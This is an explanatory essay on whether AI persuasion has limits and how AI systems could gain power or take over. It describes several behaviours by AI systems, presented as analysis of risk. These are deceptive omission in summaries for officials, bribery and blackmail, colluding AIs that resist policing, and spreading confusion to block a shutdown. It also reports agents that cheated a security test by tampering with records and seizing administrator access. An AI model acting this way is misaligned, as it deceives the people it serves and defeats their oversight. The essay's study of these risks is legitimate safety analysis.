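In 2020 Kokotajlo predicted that AI persuasion tools would improve gradually and that defences would improve too, but he thought that even modest gains could matter. If an idea spreads 10% better in each round of retelling, after 20 rounds it reaches nearly seven times as many people as it otherwise would. One tool he imagined was a "coach" that would follow a conversation and tell a human persuader what to say next. Someone the target already trusts could use it to persuade them with an AI's skill.

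Kokotajlo also thought that some ways of persuading people resemble a complicated engine, which works well only after a lot of adjustment. Suppose one approach wins over 10% of a certain type of person and another wins over 15%, but only one person in 1,000 is of that type. Telling reliably which approach is better would take conversations with about 1,400 people of that type. A canvasser who has 10,000 conversations in a career would meet about ten of them, so finding out would take about 140 careers. An AI that has a million conversations a day would have enough data by the second day. This advantage depends on people differing in many such ways. Experiments suggest that they may not, because using personal information made persuasion only slightly more effective.

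Memory might help more. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, warned in 2021 that people might form close relationships with AI companions, and that the makers could train these companions to persuade. A companion could remember every worry someone had mentioned over several years and every argument that had annoyed them. A human friend can do something like this for at most a few dozen people. However, a chatbot's conversations also leave a written record that users and journalists can search for broken promises.

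Copies of an AI could also work together. Several copies posing as strangers could get someone to count the same evidence more than once, as the guard in the earlier example did. But copies share a reputation, so if one gets caught lying, people will have reason to distrust the rest. A participant in one online discussion of AI takeover described how an AI could also coordinate people. Making a post spread on social media takes someone who understands the site's ranking algorithm and someone who knows what people like to share, and these are rarely the same person. An AI that both trusted could bring them together without persuading either to do anything they didn't already want to.

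An AI that controls what people see may not need to argue at all. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* predicts that it will usually be in people's interest to trust what an AI tells them, so the danger is that they won't notice when something is wrong, rather than that the AI will talk them into something as a salesman would. For example, an official might ask an assistant to summarise 40 reports on whether a new AI system is safe. Ten of the reports contain serious warnings, but the assistant mentions only two. Every sentence in the summary could still be true. The official could catch the omission by reading the reports, but she uses the assistant to avoid that work.

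### How technology becomes social power

An AI that had reached the limit of persuasive skill might still be able to influence people with cures, money or secrets. A doctor who has saved your child doesn't have to be eloquent for you to take her advice. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that an AI's advice is always right, and that otherwise it is right half the time. After ten correct pieces of advice in a row, you should be 99% sure that it is the reliable kind. But an AI that was behaving well only until it had a chance to seize power would have the same record.

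Politicians might also rely on such an AI because they could blame it for unpopular decisions. An AI could also earn or steal money and use it to pay people, who wouldn't need to know who they were working for. If it could break into private messages, it could blackmail the few people who controlled something it wanted.

Carl Shulman, who studies risks from advanced AI, gave a larger-scale example in a 2023 interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He suggested that an AI could offer technology to countries that cooperated with it. A government losing a war might accept better weapons from almost anyone, just as Cortés's allies valued his soldiers more than his speeches.

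Drugs and devices that act on the brain are more speculative. Kokotajlo mentioned rumours of drugs that make people suggestible, and pointed out that alcohol already lowers inhibitions. The CIA looked for such a drug for years without finding a reliable one, but its chemists could test only a small number of substances. An AI that was very good at designing drugs could search through many more, although someone would still have to give the target the drug. A brain implant could give a persuader measurements that a chat window can't, but very few people have implants.

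Whether these methods count as persuasion depends on the definition:

| What the AI uses | Why the person goes along | Is it persuasion? |
|---|---|---|
| Cures or good advice | Its record makes its next claim believable | Yes, but the skill behind it is technological |
| A bribe | They want the money | Not on the economists' definition |
| Blackmail | They fear exposure | Not on the economists' definition |
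| A forged video | They believe something false | Yes, as manipulation |
| A drug or brain device | It changes how they think or feel | No, though it could make them easier to persuade |

Simon defines persuasion even more narrowly, as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. This definition would also exclude the forged video.

The argument for a ceiling has to use one definition of social skill throughout. If social skill includes every way to get people to do what you want, the first premise conflicts with the second, because better technology keeps adding more. If it includes only communication, both premises could be true, and an AI could still have millions of people working for it because it paid or cured them. In that case, "power through technology" would include a great deal of power over people.

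Some of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as persuasion. One critic of the post on misaligned AIs accepted that people would be tempted to defer to a very capable AI on every question of strategy, but attributed this to the AI's competence and thought it odd to call it persuasion.

But if the narrow claim is right, an AI with no money, tools or reputation, and only a text channel to a stranger, should be no more persuasive than a great human talker. Developers who believed this would worry less about what an AI says and more about its access to bank accounts, laboratories and private data.

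### Access, authentication and rival advice

The people with the most power are usually the hardest to reach, but the heads of AI companies can talk to their own models whenever they like. Some writers consider them the obvious first targets, because an AI that controlled such a company could put hidden flaws in the software it writes for others and talk to hundreds of millions of users.

Trying to recruit such people would be risky. Suppose an AI needs help from any one of 20 executives, and each has a 3% chance of agreeing. If refusals have no consequences for the AI and the executives decide independently, it has a 46% chance of success. If one refusal in five leads to someone shutting it down, the chance falls to 13%.

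Authentication, or checking that people are who they claim to be, protects against a different kind of attack. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with AI-generated fakes of senior colleagues. Calling one of those colleagues on a number the employee already had would probably have exposed the fraud. Organisations can also require two people to approve a large payment. If a fraudster has an independent 10% chance of fooling each of them, the chance of fooling both is 1%.

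An AI would also have to compete with the human experts who advise decision-makers. The critic of the post on misaligned AIs expected an AI's influence to resemble that of these experts. Human advisers often have their own agendas, and many exaggerate the threats their field studies. Politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little, but democracies have survived this. The author replied that human advisers have had limited reach, and that politicians have done most of the important thinking themselves. An AI might advise thousands of officials at once and write the summaries they use to check its advice. The comparison is therefore reassuring only while officials have other sources and time to consult them.

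Defenders can use AI too. Mowshowitz, in *AI #156 Part 2*, quotes an employment lawyer who used to receive complaints about as long as an email. Some now run to 30 pages, and she suspects people are writing them with AI. Mowshowitz replies that the recipient can have an AI turn the 30 pages back into a paragraph and then ask it about the details. That would remove much of the advantage of using AI to write at length.

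This defence works less well where an institution has to respond to certain words. Patrick McKenzie, a writer on finance quoted in the same post, calls these "magic words". A complaint that cites the right rule can oblige a bank or government office to investigate, whoever wrote it. Institutions could manage these procedures partly because few people knew the right words, but an AI can supply them to everybody.

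Equal tools also protect people only if the defender's AI is on their side. Shulman told Patel that some safety plans rely on one AI to police others. If all of them wanted to take over, they could wait and act together. An independent system from another company would be a better check, as Gemini was for Allan Brooks when he asked it about his supposed discovery. Kokotajlo was not confident that access would stay equal, because large movements would have more money and data to improve their tools.

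### Takeover with and without human help

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. He defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and the US president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. The introduction to the published lectures, by Christiano and Wiblin, lists four areas where he thinks AIs could have an advantage over humanity: hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons.

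The political methods he described don't require superhuman eloquence. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that an AI could "recruit human allies or … play off humans with conflicting goals". If a government tried to shut it down, the AI could also spread confusion about who was to blame, so that people might not know whether an AI was out of control or a government or technology company was abusing one.

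Preventing people from cooperating can take much less skill than winning them over. Suppose a shutdown needs five governments and companies to agree, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing. The chance that all five agree is 59%. If an AI sows enough doubt to lower each one's chance to 70%, the chance that all five agree falls to 17%, even though each would still probably agree. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's further point that anyone who stopped using AI while others kept using it would run risks of their own. An AI could therefore discourage a shutdown with arguments that were partly true.

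A ceiling on persuasion would weaken some accounts of AI takeover much more than others. It would most weaken those in which an AI talks a suspicious guard into releasing it or converts a hostile public with words alone. It would have less effect on accounts in which an AI finds people who already want what it offers, and very little on accounts in which it hacks computers or builds weapons.

An AI that gained influence through technology would still need some human help at the start, because people own the laboratories and factories. In one discussion, a commenter asked what an AI would do if it could persuade anyone but couldn't run civilisation without humans. Another answered that it would convince everyone it was safe, speed up robot production, and take over once the robots could do the work. Much of this would need only ordinary persuasion, since many companies and governments already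 want more robots. It would also take time, during which people could notice what was happening and change their minds.

Technology can also reduce the number of people who have to agree. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group of humans could use AI to seize power, for example with an AI workforce loyal only to a country's leader. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders to obey, and each independently has a 70% chance of obeying. The coup succeeds about 3% of the time. If obedient machines replace seven of the commanders, it succeeds 34% of the time, even though the leader is no more persuasive. Rose Hadshar told Qureshi that the checks on political power developed over centuries to work at human speed and might not hold against vast numbers of fast AI workers.

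The incident Christiano treats as a warning involved hacking rather than persuasion. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he described AI agents that cheated in a computer-security test by tampering with records, attacking the platform Hugging Face and gaining administrator access to the OpenAI system that ran the test. He thinks the agents followed nearly the same path as an attempted takeover, except that they did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for complete control.

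These are large exceptions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks many people doubt that such an incident could snowball, and that this doubt is a central point of disagreement. He agrees with Christiano that it could, but lists several better outcomes. For example, an AI might get its high score and pursue nothing further, or people might notice the problem in time to fix it.

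Christiano's estimates of the risk of a catastrophic loss of control cover all the routes together, so they don't help settle how much of it comes from persuasion. In September he put the risk at 4% within a year and 15% within three. In November he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk for the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He describes such numbers as subjective.

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, thinks the whole danger is invented. He told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that people worry about it mainly because of science fiction, and he compared the danger to the risk of aliens landing tomorrow. He has argued that artificial general intelligence may already exist, so his doubts don't come from a low opinion of AI. They would apply equally to an AI that could persuade anyone of anything.

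Kaplan is right that being able to imagine a route to takeover doesn't make it likely. But the comparison with aliens is weak, because nobody has seen aliens, while companies are building more capable AI every year and have already lost control of some of it for short periods. Kaplan accepts that biological warfare is a real danger to humanity. In Shulman's account, an AI could threaten governments with biological weapons to stop them from resisting it, and a government can take such a threat seriously without finding the AI persuasive.
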